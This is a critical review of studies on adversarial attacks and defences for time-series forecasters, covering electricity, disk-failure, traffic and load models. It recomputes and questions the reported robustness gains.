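The electricity data come from one household's meter, which logged a reading every minute from late 2006 to late 2010. Krishan's team averaged the readings over each day, which left about 1,400 days, and kept a tenth of them for testing. The forecaster predicts the next day's average power from seven measurements of the day before, scaled from 0 to 1. It is an LSTM with 100 units, but its input covers only one day, so it has no earlier steps to remember and is in effect an ordinary network with seven inputs. Longer windows increased the test error. On clean data, the chosen model's RMSE was 0.0764.

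The disk data come from Backblaze, a storage company that publishes sensor readings from its drives. Krishan and colleagues took one Seagate model and used the readings from the last five days before each failure. Their network, an encoder-decoder LSTM, compresses five days of readings into a list of numbers, then uses that list to predict the days remaining at each of the five steps. Its RMSE on clean data was 0.0715 days, or under two hours. For both tasks, the team chose the version with the lowest error on the test data, so the clean errors are somewhat lower than they would be on new data.

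An error of under two hours is suspiciously small, because the Backblaze records give only the date of a failure. One possible explanation is that each window holds the last five days of one disk. The correct output would then be the same countdown every time, and a network could learn it without using the readings. Krishan and colleagues don't say exactly how they cut the windows.

### The budgets and the damage

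The team attacked both models with FGSM and BIM. BIM used steps of 0.01, and slightly more of them than needed to reach the edge of the budget. On the electricity data, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, FGSM raised the RMSE by 54% to 390% and BIM raised it by 68% to 499%. Some of BIM's larger effect may be an artefact, because the published pseudocode clips each reading relative to its latest value instead of its original one. This could let the attack exceed its budget by up to a fifth.

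At a budget of 0.2, the increases were 298% for FGSM and 394% for BIM, about 24 and 17 times those that Mode and Hoque measured for their LSTM on hourly averages from the same household. The difference more likely comes from the daily averaging and the model than from the attack algorithms, which Krishan and colleagues credit, because both teams used FGSM and BIM. Daily averages vary less than hourly ones, so the same budget is larger relative to that variation. Current and power also have a correlation of 1 in the daily data, and ordinary training can easily give two such inputs large weights of opposite sign. This pattern made one of the two linear forecasters in the worked example so fragile.

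A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full scale, although Krishan and colleagues describe the changes to the inputs as almost imperceptible. At the larger budgets, the plotted forecasts of household power fall below zero, which a simple range check would catch.

For the disks they used budgets from 3 to 11, because budgets between 0.05 and 0.2 had raised the error by less than 5%. They conclude that the disk model is inherently robust to small perturbations, but the disk readings run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 0.2 is less than a thousandth of the scale. The largest disk budget, 11, is 4.3% of the scale, below the smallest electricity budget. At 4.3%, FGSM raised the disk model's error by 317%, whereas at 5% it raised the electricity model's error by 54%. The disk model is therefore the more fragile of the two relative to its clean error. Still, the worst attack on it produced an error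 of 0.36 days, or about nine hours, which would hardly matter to someone deciding when to replace a disk.

### Training on tampered copies of the data

Krishan and colleagues call their more successful defence data augmentation-based adversarial training. It has four steps.

1. Train a forecaster on clean data and freeze it.
2. Attack every training window on this frozen model, once at each of the five budgets.
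3. Stack the five tampered copies on top of the clean data, and give every copy the original targets.
4. Train a new forecaster on the stack, which is six times the size of the original data.

The team did this separately for FGSM and BIM. They give results for the FGSM-trained models under FGSM and the BIM-trained models under BIM, but none for a model trained on one attack and tested on the other. These are the errors on the electricity data, with the results of the layer-wise defence, described below, in the last two columns:

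| Attack, in training and test | Budget | Undefended | Augmentation | Layer-wise, fixed | Layer-wise, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| | 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| | 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.089 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.093 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
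| BIM | none | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| | 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| | 0.10 | 0.203 | 0.092 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| | 0.15 | 0.287 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.111 |
| | 0.20 | 0.378 | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.117 |
| | 0.25 | 0.458 | 0.107 | 0.132 | 0.122 |

And on the disk data, in days:

| Attack, in training and test | Budget | Undefended | Augmentation | Layer-wise, fixed | Layer-wise, random |
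|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| | 3 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| | 5 | 0.168 | 0.024 | 0.117 | 0.141 |
| | 7 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.140 |
| | 9 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| | 11 | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| BIM | none | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| | 3 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.040 |
| | 5 | 0.190 | 0.013 | 0.160 | 0.048 |
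| | 7 | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.197 | 0.057 |
| | 9 | 0.307 | 0.013 | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| | 11 | 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.082 |

Augmentation gave the lowest error in every row with an attack, and on the electricity data it raised the clean error by at most 5%. Hardening usually makes a forecaster slightly worse on clean data, but on the disk data it cut the clean error by 71% with FGSM and 82% with BIM. Much of the gain there is therefore unrelated to attacks. One likely cause is that the augmented training set is six times as large, so the network gets six times as many updates in each pass through the data, and the original model may have needed more training. A control model trained on six clean copies of the data would have settled this, but Krishan and colleagues don't report one.

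The BIM-trained disk model also had the same error, 0.013 days, on clean data and at every attack budget. A network that reproduced the countdown of remaining days without using the disk's readings would show the same pattern. Attacks on the readings would not affect it, but it could not tell a failing disk from a healthy one.

### Shifting the gradients layer by layer

The other defence adapts a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018 for grading the health of hard drives when failing drives are rare in the data. In each round of training:

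1. Run the data through the network, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights as usual.
2. Take the gradients in every layer and push each entry further in the direction it already points, by adding ε · sign(gradient).
3. Run the data through again and update the weights a second time.

In the fixed version, ε is the average of the budgets the attacker is expected to use, which is 0.15 for electricity and 7 for disks. In the random version, training draws ε from the expected range each time.

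This resembles FGSM in form, but it changes the size of the weight updates rather than the sensor readings, so the network never trains on a tampered window. With ε at 0.15, a gradient of 0.02 becomes 0.17 and a gradient of 0.002 becomes 0.152, so a weight that barely affects the loss gets almost as large an update as one that affects it ten times more. There is also no reason to set ε to the attacker's budget, because the budget is in units of sensor readings and a weight gradient is not.

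On the disk data, FGSM training gave higher errors than no defence at the smallest attack budget. The error was 0.125 for the fixed version and 0.142 for the random one, compared with 0.124 for the undefended model. Krishan and colleagues explain this by saying that training with an average ε of 7 did not prepare the model for an attack with an ε of 3. But the training had already raised the errors on clean data to 0.142 and 0.146, twice the undefended model's.

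On the electricity data, the FGSM versions look robust because their error stays between 0.098 and 0.105 at every attack budget, but their clean error is more than a quarter higher than the undefended model's. A forecaster that mostly predicted the average day would also have a nearly constant error, and Krishan and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

### Where 72.41% and 94.81% come from

Both headline figures compare the BIM-trained model's error on clean data with the undefended model's error on tampered data. The undefended electricity model's RMSE under BIM averaged 0.2907 over the five budgets. The BIM-trained model's RMSE on clean test data was 0.0802, and 1 − 0.0802/0.2907 is 72.41%. For the disks, the same calculation with 0.0129 and 0.2487 gives 94.81%.

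A fair comparison would use the hardened models' errors on tampered data, which Krishan and colleagues list as 0.0949 for electricity and 0.0130 for hard disks. The reductions are then about 67% and 94.8%. The electricity error is still slightly too low, since 0.0949 matches the RMSE over all six copies of the test set, one of which is clean. Averaging the hardened model's errors over only the five tampered copies gives 0.097, a reduction of 66.5%. The same correction barely changes the disk figure, because that model's error was the same with and without tampering.

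An average percentage also depends heavily on which budgets it includes. On the electricity data, augmentation with BIM cut the error by 33% at the smallest budget and 77% at the largest, mainly because the undefended model gets much worse as the budget grows. Including larger budgets would have raised the average without improving the hardened model.

### The attacks used in the test

Krishan and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the test attacks on the hardened models, but their pseudocode suggests they didn't. It tests the hardened forecaster on the augmented data, whose tampered copies were generated using the frozen original model, and no later step computes new ones.

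The disk results also suggest that the attacks did not follow the hardened models' own gradients. For the model with fixed layer-wise training, FGSM lowered the error from 0.142 on clean data to 0.113 at a budget of 9. This alone is weak evidence, because FGSM's single long step can overshoot. But BIM at a budget of 3 also lowered the error of the model with random layer-wise training, from 0.046 to 0.040. BIM takes about 300 tiny steps at this budget, so following that model's own gradients should hardly ever have lowered the error.

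The test therefore most likely measured protection against an attacker who has the old model and doesn't know that the operator has replaced it. That is a real situation, and augmentation seems to handle it well. An attacker who computes fresh examples on the new model could do considerably more damage, as the linear example with stored windows showed, and the published errors set no limit on how much. Krishan and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work. (They do claim "transferability", but by this they mean that the same attacks and defences worked on a second dataset.)

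### Seven networks and three attacks

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, asked whether some kinds of network recover better than others. They trained seven designs on five forecasting tasks and one classification task, attacked each with FGSM, BIM and PGD, and retrained it on a mixture of clean and tampered data. They state that they tested the hardened models on the original perturbed test data, so these too are stored examples. Here are the RMSEs for two of the tasks under PGD:

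| Network | Power use: clean | Attacked | After training | Hurricane strength: clean | Attacked | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| CNN | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
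| CNN-LSTM | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The table gives little support for Galib and Bashyal's conclusion that the LSTM and the GRU recover slightly better than the other networks. On power use, all seven networks end with errors between 0.07 and 0.09, and the GRU's error drops most because the attack had raised it most. On hurricanes, the GRU does recover best, but the LSTM's error is higher after adversarial training than before. Adversarial training also reduced the simple recurrent network's accuracy under BIM from 73% to 66% on the classification task, which was to tell from brain signals whether a person's eyes were open. Results differ much more between tasks than between networks, which is some evidence that the choice of network matters less than the data.

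The comparison between attacks is harder to trust. FGSM did the most damage overall, raising the LSTM's error on power use to 0.26, compared with 0.09 for BIM. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input, but so does FGSM. A likelier reason is that they tuned the budget and step size separately for each attack and model. They used steps of 0.1 to 0.2 with budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, so one or two steps could cross the whole budget, and BIM lost the advantage of taking small steps. They also found PGD the hardest attack to recover from, yet the LSTM's error after training was highest under BIM on three of the five forecasting tasks. They give no clean errors for the hardened models, so the training's effect on accuracy without an attack is unknown.

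Language models can now write LSTM forecasters that are about as accurate as hand-tuned ones. *Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models* (Ghahremani, Podshyvalin and Taheri, 2026) tested such forecasters against three attacks, covering both poisoned training data and perturbed inputs, and matched each attack with a defence. The defences reduced the loss of accuracy, but the forecasters remained vulnerable. This is unsurprising, because a gradient attack exploits the trained weights, whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

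Another option is to change the network itself. Patel (2025), in *Transformers in Time-Series Forecasting*, modified a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, by adding modules that randomly vary which parts of the input it attends to. On two datasets, this kept errors lower under FGSM and BIM without adversarial training, and accuracy on clean data stayed about the same. But the randomness also makes gradients less reliable for the attacker, so a convincing test would have to average the gradient over many random draws before each step.

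### Load forecasting in 2020: attacks from templates

Before these experiments, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) had trained a forecaster on anticipated attacks in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their forecaster was a small feed-forward network that predicts the next day's average electricity load from the past week's 168 hourly readings. They generated the training examples once, before training began, using three attacks that don't use gradients. A scaling attack multiplies a run of readings by a constant, a ramping attack raises readings gradually and then lets them fall back, and a random attack multiplies readings scattered through the week.

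Any change to the readings changes the forecast, so Tang's group argued that a search for the worst input is hardly needed in forecasting. But some changes move the forecast far more than others, and an attacker can find them by following the gradient. Tang's group did not test against such an attacker.

They were more careful than Krishan's team to limit the loss of accuracy on clean data. The undefended network's average percentage error was 7.6%, and they rejected any training set-up that pushed it above 10%, which ruled out most of them. Doubling the latest two hourly readings in the training examples raised the clean error to 9.8%, and doubling the latest ten raised it to 24.6%. Presumably the network had learned to treat high recent readings as inflated, so it forecast too little when the high demand was real.

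Tang and colleagues also tested each hardened model on the other kinds of attack, which Krishan's team did not do. A network trained on scaling attacks withstood ramping and random attacks about as well as networks trained on those. All three did better than the undefended network when the attack was strong, but slightly worse when it was weak or absent. However, the three attack templates are similar, and the attacks in these comparisons all raised the readings. A network that has learned to discount high readings could do worse than the undefended one if an attacker lowers the readings instead.

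Because the hardened network is less accurate on data that hasn't been attacked, Tang and colleagues suggest running it only after an anomaly detector has raised an alarm. This would avoid most of the loss in accuracy, but an attack that stayed below the detector's threshold would reach the undefended forecaster.

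## Traffic and electricity series attacked through related series

Krishan and colleagues let their attacker change every input to the household forecast, but an attacker can take a less direct route against a forecaster that handles many series at once. In *Towards Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) shifted the forecast for a target series by changing only the histories of a few related series. The final version, *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their motivating example is a financial firm that forecasts a client's share price. Someone could distort the forecast by trading only in a handful of other shares, so monitoring trades in the client's shares would reveal nothing unusual.

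The main forecaster was DeepVAR, a recurrent network that takes in the recent past of all the series together and outputs a joint probability distribution over their next values. To forecast, one draws perhaps 100 possible futures from that distribution and takes their median, 90th percentile and so on. Related series tend to move together, so the history of one helps to predict another, and the indirect attack exploits this dependence.

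For the electricity experiments, Liu's team trained DeepVAR on ten series of hourly consumption from a dataset of 370 customers. The model forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 96. The attacker wanted to shift the forecast of the first customer's consumption in the last of the 24 hours, and the published losses measure the error in that forecast alone.

### Choosing which series to change

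The attack δ can be written as a table with one row per series and one column per hour. No entry may exceed the budget, the target's row must be zero, and at most κ rows may contain changes, where κ is the sparsity limit. With ten series, one of which is the target, κ = 9 lets the attacker change all the others.

The budget is large, since the attacker may change each reading by up to half its own value in the 2022 version and by up to half the largest past reading in the final version. Liu and colleagues describe sparse attacks as hard to notice, but they did not test them against a detector. A customer whose recorded consumption jumped by half for four days might well attract attention.

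The deterministic attack goes like this.

1. Draw a forecast from the model on clean data, and set the attacker's goal at half or double that value.
2. Change all ten series by gradient descent to bring the average forecast close to the goal, clipping each change to the budget.
3. Add up the absolute changes in each of the other series, keep the κ rows with the largest totals, and set the remaining rows to zero, including the target's.

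The team ran the attack with both goals and reported the larger of the two errors. Step 2 requires a gradient through a random draw. The usual method is to write each draw as a mean plus a spread times noise, and hold the noise fixed while differentiating.

The weak point is step 3. Step 2 tunes all the changes to work together, and step 3 then throws some of them away without retuning the rest. The discarded rows always include the target's own history, which is probably where the most useful changes were. Finding the best κ series is intractable when there are hundreds to choose from, but there are only 84 ways to choose three out of nine, so Liu's team could have run the optimisation separately on each. A stronger attack of the same kind was therefore within reach. (Other attackers save effort along the time axis instead. Wu and colleagues, whose method Su and colleagues describe, change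 only selected time steps.)

The probabilistic attack replaces the two stages with a small network, which Liu and colleagues call a sparse layer. Given the current window, it outputs a normal distribution of changes for each series. It also learns a probability rᵢ of changing series i at all:

rᵢ = κ · √γᵢ / ( √d · √(γ₁ + … + γ_d) )

Here d is the number of series and the γᵢ are learned positive weights. These probabilities add up to at most κ for any weights, so the attack stays within the sparsity limit on average, but individual draws can exceed it. With equal weights and κ = 1, each of the nine other series has a one-in-ten chance of being changed, and more than a fifth of the draws change two or more, which gives the probabilistic attack some extra freedom at the same κ. The formula also restricts the attacker, because a network that puts all its weight on the most useful series can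 change it in only 32% of draws.

### Training against a learned attacker

Liu and colleagues could also use the sparse layer as a defence, because gradients can train it. They start with an untrained forecaster and an untrained attacker and update them in turn. In each round, the attacker adjusts its weights to push the average forecast further from the true outcome. The forecaster then trains on windows altered by this attacker, with the true outcomes as targets. It isn't known during training which series a real adversary will target or how many they will change, so the attacker may alter any series and has its own κ, chosen in advance.

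PGD training computes the attack on every window from scratch and then discards the result. Liu's attacker retains what it has learned from one round to the next and produces its changes in a single pass, which takes far less computation. It can also learn which series to change, while PGD's clipping step has no way to select them.

A single network has to find effective changes for every window, so its attack on any particular window may be much weaker than the worst case. The published algorithm also updates this network only once for each update of the forecaster. With PGD, one can at least check whether the attack is weak by adding steps or restarts.

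The attacker and the forecaster also optimise different objectives, since the attacker maximises the distance between the average forecast and the outcome, while the forecaster maximises the probability it gave to the outcome. The procedure is therefore not quite the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, and Danskin's theorem doesn't directly support it. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their defence with PGD training, so their results don't show which is better.

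### Noise and randomised smoothing

They compared it instead with two defences based on random noise. The simpler one, noise augmentation, involves no attacker. It multiplies every training reading by 1 + ξ, where ξ is random with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, so the model learns from readings that are typically off by about 10%.

Randomised smoothing also adds noise at prediction time. The operator makes many noisy copies of the input window, runs the forecaster on each, draws one possible future from each run, and uses the collected draws as the forecast. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method from image classification to forecasters that handle one series at a time, and Liu's team extended it to forecasters that handle many at once. Smoothing works on any trained forecaster, but both teams applied it to a model trained on noisy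 data, so in Liu's experiments it differs from training on noisy data alone only in the noise added at prediction time. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) uses the forecasting form of smoothing as a comparison defence against a different threat, in which the attacker plants a hidden pattern in the training data.

Smoothing comes with a proven bound, which adversarial training lacks. Let G(r) be the probability that the smoothed forecast is no higher than r on the clean window, and G_δ(r) the same probability on the tampered one. Then for every r

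|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d / σ) · ‖δ‖₂

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The idea behind the proof is that noise blurs the two windows together. If the tampering is small compared with the noise, most noisy copies of the tampered window could just as well have come from the clean one, so the two sets of forecasts must look alike. The bound holds for any forecaster and any attack method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

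If the right-hand side is 0.05, the median of the tampered forecast must lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the clean one. This doesn't make the forecast accurate, since a smoothed model can be stable and wrong. It also doesn't limit the forecast's mean, because the attack could move that 5% of the probability to arbitrarily high values. Yoon and colleagues define robustness by a stricter measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one forecast into the other. A small Wasserstein distance keeps the mean of the tampered forecast close to that of the clean one.

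The bound guarantees nothing for the attacks in these experiments. It is informative only when its right-hand side is below 1, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With ten series and σ = 0.1, ‖δ‖₂ must therefore be under 0.032, which is about 0.3% per reading when spread over the 96 hours of one series. Tightening the last step of the proof replaces √d with about 0.8 and raises this limit to 1.3%, but the attacker could change readings by around 50%. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes but would also blur the forecasts.

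The proof also assumes noise of a fixed size added to every reading, but Liu's team multiplied the readings by random factors, so a reading of zero gets no noise. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the smoothed models they tested.

### The losses on traffic and electricity

Liu and colleagues score forecasts by the weighted quantile loss. For a quantile level α, a forecast quantile q and an outcome x, it is

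wQL(α) = 2 · Σ [ α · max(x − q, 0) + (1 − α) · max(q − x, 0) ] / Σ |x|

If consumption is 100, a 90th-percentile forecast of 80 has a loss of 0.36 and one of 120 has a loss of only 0.04, because a 90th percentile should lie above most outcomes. The published figures are averages of the loss over the levels 0.1 to 0.9. For a forecast with no spread, that average equals the error as a fraction of the outcome, so a loss of 0.83 is about as bad as such a forecast missing by 83%.

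On the Traffic dataset, the undefended DeepVAR had a loss of 0.4635 under the deterministic attack at κ = 9. Noise augmentation reduced the loss to 0.4058, smoothing to 0.4240, and training against the learned attacker to 0.1970, a 57% cut. These figures have no error margins. In a second Traffic experiment, where the attack targeted the first step of the forecast, training against the learned attacker gave a smaller but still large improvement, with a loss of 0.3822 ± 0.18 compared with 0.6479 ± 0.29 for the undefended model.

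The electricity results are much less favourable:

| Attack | κ | Undefended | Noise augmentation | Smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | no attack | 0.2853 | 0.2288 | 0.2176 | 0.2154 |
| | 1 | 0.3410 | 0.2949 | 0.2826 | 0.2990 |
| | 3 | 0.4559 | 0.3655 | 0.3757 | 0.3775 |
| | 5 | 0.5770 | 0.5554 | 0.5560 | 0.5273 |
| | 7 | 0.6687 | 0.7076 | 0.7072 | 0.6506 |
| | 9 | 0.8282 | 0.8412 | 0.8327 | 0.7503 |
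| Probabilistic | no attack | 0.2909 | 0.2374 | 0.2237 | 0.2342 |
| | 1 | 0.4364 | 0.5923 | 0.5940 | 0.4935 |
| | 3 | 0.7245 | 0.5738 | 0.4581 | 0.8079 |
| | 5 | 0.9143 | 0.8422 | 0.9276 | 0.5265 |
| | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.8267 | 1.0100 | 0.6161 |
| | 9 | 1.0317 | 0.8139 | 0.8919 | 0.6466 |

The attack works. Changing one other customer's history raised the undefended model's loss by 20%, and changing five doubled it, or tripled it with the probabilistic attack. At κ = 9, the deterministic attack threw the average forecast off by 111% of the true value, roughly the doubling the attacker wanted.

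Under the deterministic attack, training against the learned attacker lowered the loss at κ = 9 from 0.8282 to 0.7503. But the hardened model's loss was also 0.07 lower with no attack, which accounts for nine-tenths of that gain. The attack added 0.54 to the undefended model's loss and 0.53 to the hardened model's. The training therefore improved forecasts of this customer's consumption but hardly made the model more robust to this attack. All three defences cut the clean loss by a fifth or more, so the undefended model had probably overfitted, and almost any noise in training would have helped it.

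The defence reduced total loss by 37% to 42% at κ = 5 and above against the probabilistic attack, the kind of attack it had trained on. But at κ = 3 the hardened model did worse than the undefended one (0.8079 against 0.7245), and at κ = 1 all three defences did worse than no defence.

The hardened model's loss also falls from 0.8079 at κ = 3 to 0.5265 at κ = 5. The worst-case loss should not fall, because an attacker who may change five series can choose to change only three. If the κ = 3 figure is right, the worst-case loss at κ = 5, 7 and 9 is at least 0.81, and the gain at κ = 9 shrinks from 37% to 22%. The drop probably occurred because some of the test attacks, which are networks that have to be trained, were trained badly. A poorly trained attacker could also explain the undefended model's oddly good result at κ = 1.

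### Error margins and recomputed attacks

The margins on the electricity losses are wide. At κ = 9 under the deterministic attack, they are ±0.28 for the undefended model and ±0.26 for the hardened one, each more than three times the gap between the two losses. The reversal at κ = 3 is no more certain, with a gap of 0.08 and margins of ±0.24 and ±0.28. The losses must vary partly because each test window contributes a single customer's consumption in a single hour. If the margins mostly reflect differences in difficulty between windows, comparing the two models window by window might still show a consistent difference, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The gains at κ = 5 and above under the probabilistic attack are larger, but the ranges still overlap.

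The paper also doesn't report whether the attacks were recomputed for each defended model, and the figures in the appendix don't make this clear. In several cases, an attack did more harm to a defended model than to the undefended one. This suggests that the attacks were recomputed, because attacks computed against one model usually do less harm to another.

Results on Wikipedia page views suggest the opposite. The deterministic attack lowered the hardened model's loss at every κ, from 0.2331 with no attack to between 0.1466 and 0.2185. The team tried pushing the forecast both up and down and kept the worse result. If the attack follows the model's own gradients, at least one direction should make the forecast worse. Random variation could also explain the lower losses, since the margins run from ±0.06 to ±0.12. If the team did reuse attacks computed on the undefended model, the losses apply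 only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, as in Krishan's tests.

### Other data and a second forecaster

On New York taxi rides, training against the learned attacker gave the lowest loss at every κ under the probabilistic attack. At κ = 9, it cut the loss by 40% under that attack, from 2.4815 to 1.4921, but by only 13% under the deterministic attack. On the electricity data, the reduction was also larger under the probabilistic attack. On the Wikipedia data, training against the learned attacker cut the loss at κ = 9 by about 65% under both attacks, but its clean loss was 42% higher than the undefended model's. Smoothing did slightly better there under the probabilistic attack (0.2745 against 0.2909) and halved the clean loss.

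The defence also did less well when the attacker could change the target's own history. When the deterministic attack was spread over all ten electricity series, the undefended model's loss was 1.0159. Noise augmentation reduced it to 0.8023 and smoothing to 0.8133, but training against the learned attacker reduced it only to 0.9415.

The clearest evidence against training on the learned attacker comes from Informer, a transformer that outputs a single forecast without probabilities. Liu and colleagues repeated the Traffic experiment with it and measured the mean squared error. At κ = 9 this was 1.31 for the undefended model, 0.83 with noise augmentation, 0.81 with smoothing and 2.18 after training against the learned attacker. The error margins were at most ±0.05, far too small to explain the gap. The model trained against the attacker also had the highest error of the four with no attack.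 The team had kept the settings from the DeepVAR experiment, so retuning might help. When they lengthened the forecast from 24 steps to 168, the four models had similar errors, between 1.18 and 1.29 at κ = 9.

### An attack computed on a single-series model

Liu's team ran one test of whether attacks transfer between models. They computed an attack on DeepAR, the single-series predecessor of DeepVAR, and fed the altered histories to DeepVAR. DeepVAR's loss was 0.288 with no attack, 0.322 under the DeepAR attack, and 0.390 under an attack computed on DeepVAR itself, so the DeepAR attack raised the loss about a third as much as the direct one. They conclude that attacks don't transfer between the two kinds of model.

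DeepAR was bound to be a poor surrogate because it forecasts each series from that series' own past. Its gradients therefore contain no information about how one customer's history affects another customer's forecast, which the attacker needs. An outsider with similar data would train a multi-series surrogate instead, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one, so their experiment doesn't show how well such attacks transfer in general.

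The same property would make DeepAR an interesting defence. Changes to the other series can't affect its forecast of the target, so it is immune to indirect attacks, but it also loses whatever accuracy those series would have added. Liu and colleagues don't include DeepAR in their comparison of defences, so it is unclear whether a hardened DeepVAR forecasts these ten customers any better than a model that forecasts each one without data from the other nine.

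## Electricity load: an attacker limited by an alarm, with and without access to the model

Liu's attacker could raise a customer's recorded consumption by half, and the experiment had no alarm to detect the change. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, added one, and their attacker may change the readings by any amount without triggering it. They hardened a forecaster of electricity load against such attacks and report a gain of about 10%, but this is relative to another hardened model. They also built an attack that needs no access to the forecaster, and it did more damage than some of their gradient attacks.

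### The forecaster and its two alarms

A state-space model keeps a list of numbers, the state, and updates it at each time step by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a weighted copy of the new reading. Its output is a weighted sum of the state, so a single layer with fixed weights is linear from input to output.

Anand and Pappas used the forecaster Spacetime. *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (Zhang, Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model, which stacks state-space layers with nonlinear layers in between. Its last layer also learns to predict its own next input, so it can extend a forecast by using its predictions as inputs. The load data came from the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021), which includes three years of hourly readings for 321 electricity customers. Anand and Pappas forecast one customer's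 next 12 hours from the previous 84. The average error was 48 kilowatts, or 6.5%, which suggests a typical load of around 740 kilowatts.

A fixed perturbation budget only roughly approximates what an operator would notice. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), which concerns electricity prices, plots the tampered inputs at several attack strengths and takes 0.1 as the highest strength that could still go unnoticed. Anand and Pappas instead define the perturbation set as every attack that does not raise the alarm rate above its normal level. The training objective is otherwise the usual min-max problem. The attacker knows the forecaster, the alarm and its threshold.

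They tried two alarms. The first uses an autoencoder that compresses each window to two numbers, and it sounds when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold they set to give four or five false alarms a month. The second sounds when the norm of the forecast error (the square root of the summed squared errors) exceeds 400, which happens two or three times a year without an attack.

The autoencoder uses only the readings, so the same attacks avoid its alarm whichever forecaster the operator runs. But a more sensitive forecaster sets off the forecast-error alarm sooner, so hardening the forecaster also changes which attacks avoid that alarm.

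The forecast-error alarm also limits the damage directly. Anand and Pappas first define it as a comparison between incoming readings and earlier forecasts, but their attack algorithm compares the forecast with its target. If the alarm covers all 12 hours, as their proof for the data-only attack assumes, an attack that doesn't trigger it can't push the average error above 400/√12, or about 115 kilowatts, on any forecaster. For the alarm to work this way, an operator would have to wait for the true loads and receive them untampered.

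Anand and Pappas argue that an alarm can permit attacks that no fixed budget would allow. In some linear systems, a steadily growing input can drive the internal state to huge values while the output stays close to zero. When the attack stops, the forecast collapses. They found this weakness in a small trained model, where the tampering would have to grow by a factor of 1.39 per step. After ten steps it would be about 27 times its starting size, so the attack works only against an alarm that doesn't check the readings themselves.

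### The training loop

Anand and Pappas first train the forecaster on clean data, then fine-tune it with the usual adversarial loop, using batches of 1,000 windows for the electricity data (about 3% of the training set). Their attack repeatedly moves the readings a fixed distance along the gradient until the next step would set off the alarm or it reaches the step limit, whereas the usual attack clips the change to a budget. It keeps the last version that doesn't set off the alarm.

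Anand and Pappas generate new attacks in each round, but they don't report how many rounds they ran. If they ran only one, they would be training on stored examples.

They call the attack PGD, although it starts from the clean window and never projects back into the permitted set. It also stops at the first alarm. A stronger attacker would keep looking for changes that raise the error further without raising the alarm score.

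### The 10% gain

Here are the results for the electricity customer, with errors in kilowatts. Attack size is the norm of the changes to the 84 readings. The last column, which is not in the original table, subtracts each model's clean error before dividing.

| Limit on the attack | Clean error | Attack size | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack | Added error per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
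| No hardening | 48.18 | not tested | not tested | – | – |
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.354 | 0.281 |
| Forecast-error alarm | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.457 | 0.261 |
| Fixed limit on the input | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.388 | 0.271 |

The 10% comes from comparing 0.35 with 0.39, the rounded errors per unit of attack for the autoencoder alarm and the fixed limit. Without rounding, the difference is 8.6%. Anand and Pappas conclude that training against the autoencoder alarm gives the more robust model, but dividing the error by the attack size favours whichever model faced the largest attack. Each model has an error of about 46 kilowatts even without an attack, and dividing by a larger attack shrinks that part of the result. Subtracting this error first reverses the ranking of the three models.

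Even the corrected figures are a poor basis for ranking the models, because each model faced an attack of a different kind and size. A fair test would run the same attacks on all of them and on the unhardened model. Without the unhardened model's error under attack, we can't tell whether hardening made this forecaster more robust. The training did lower clean error by about 4%, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting.

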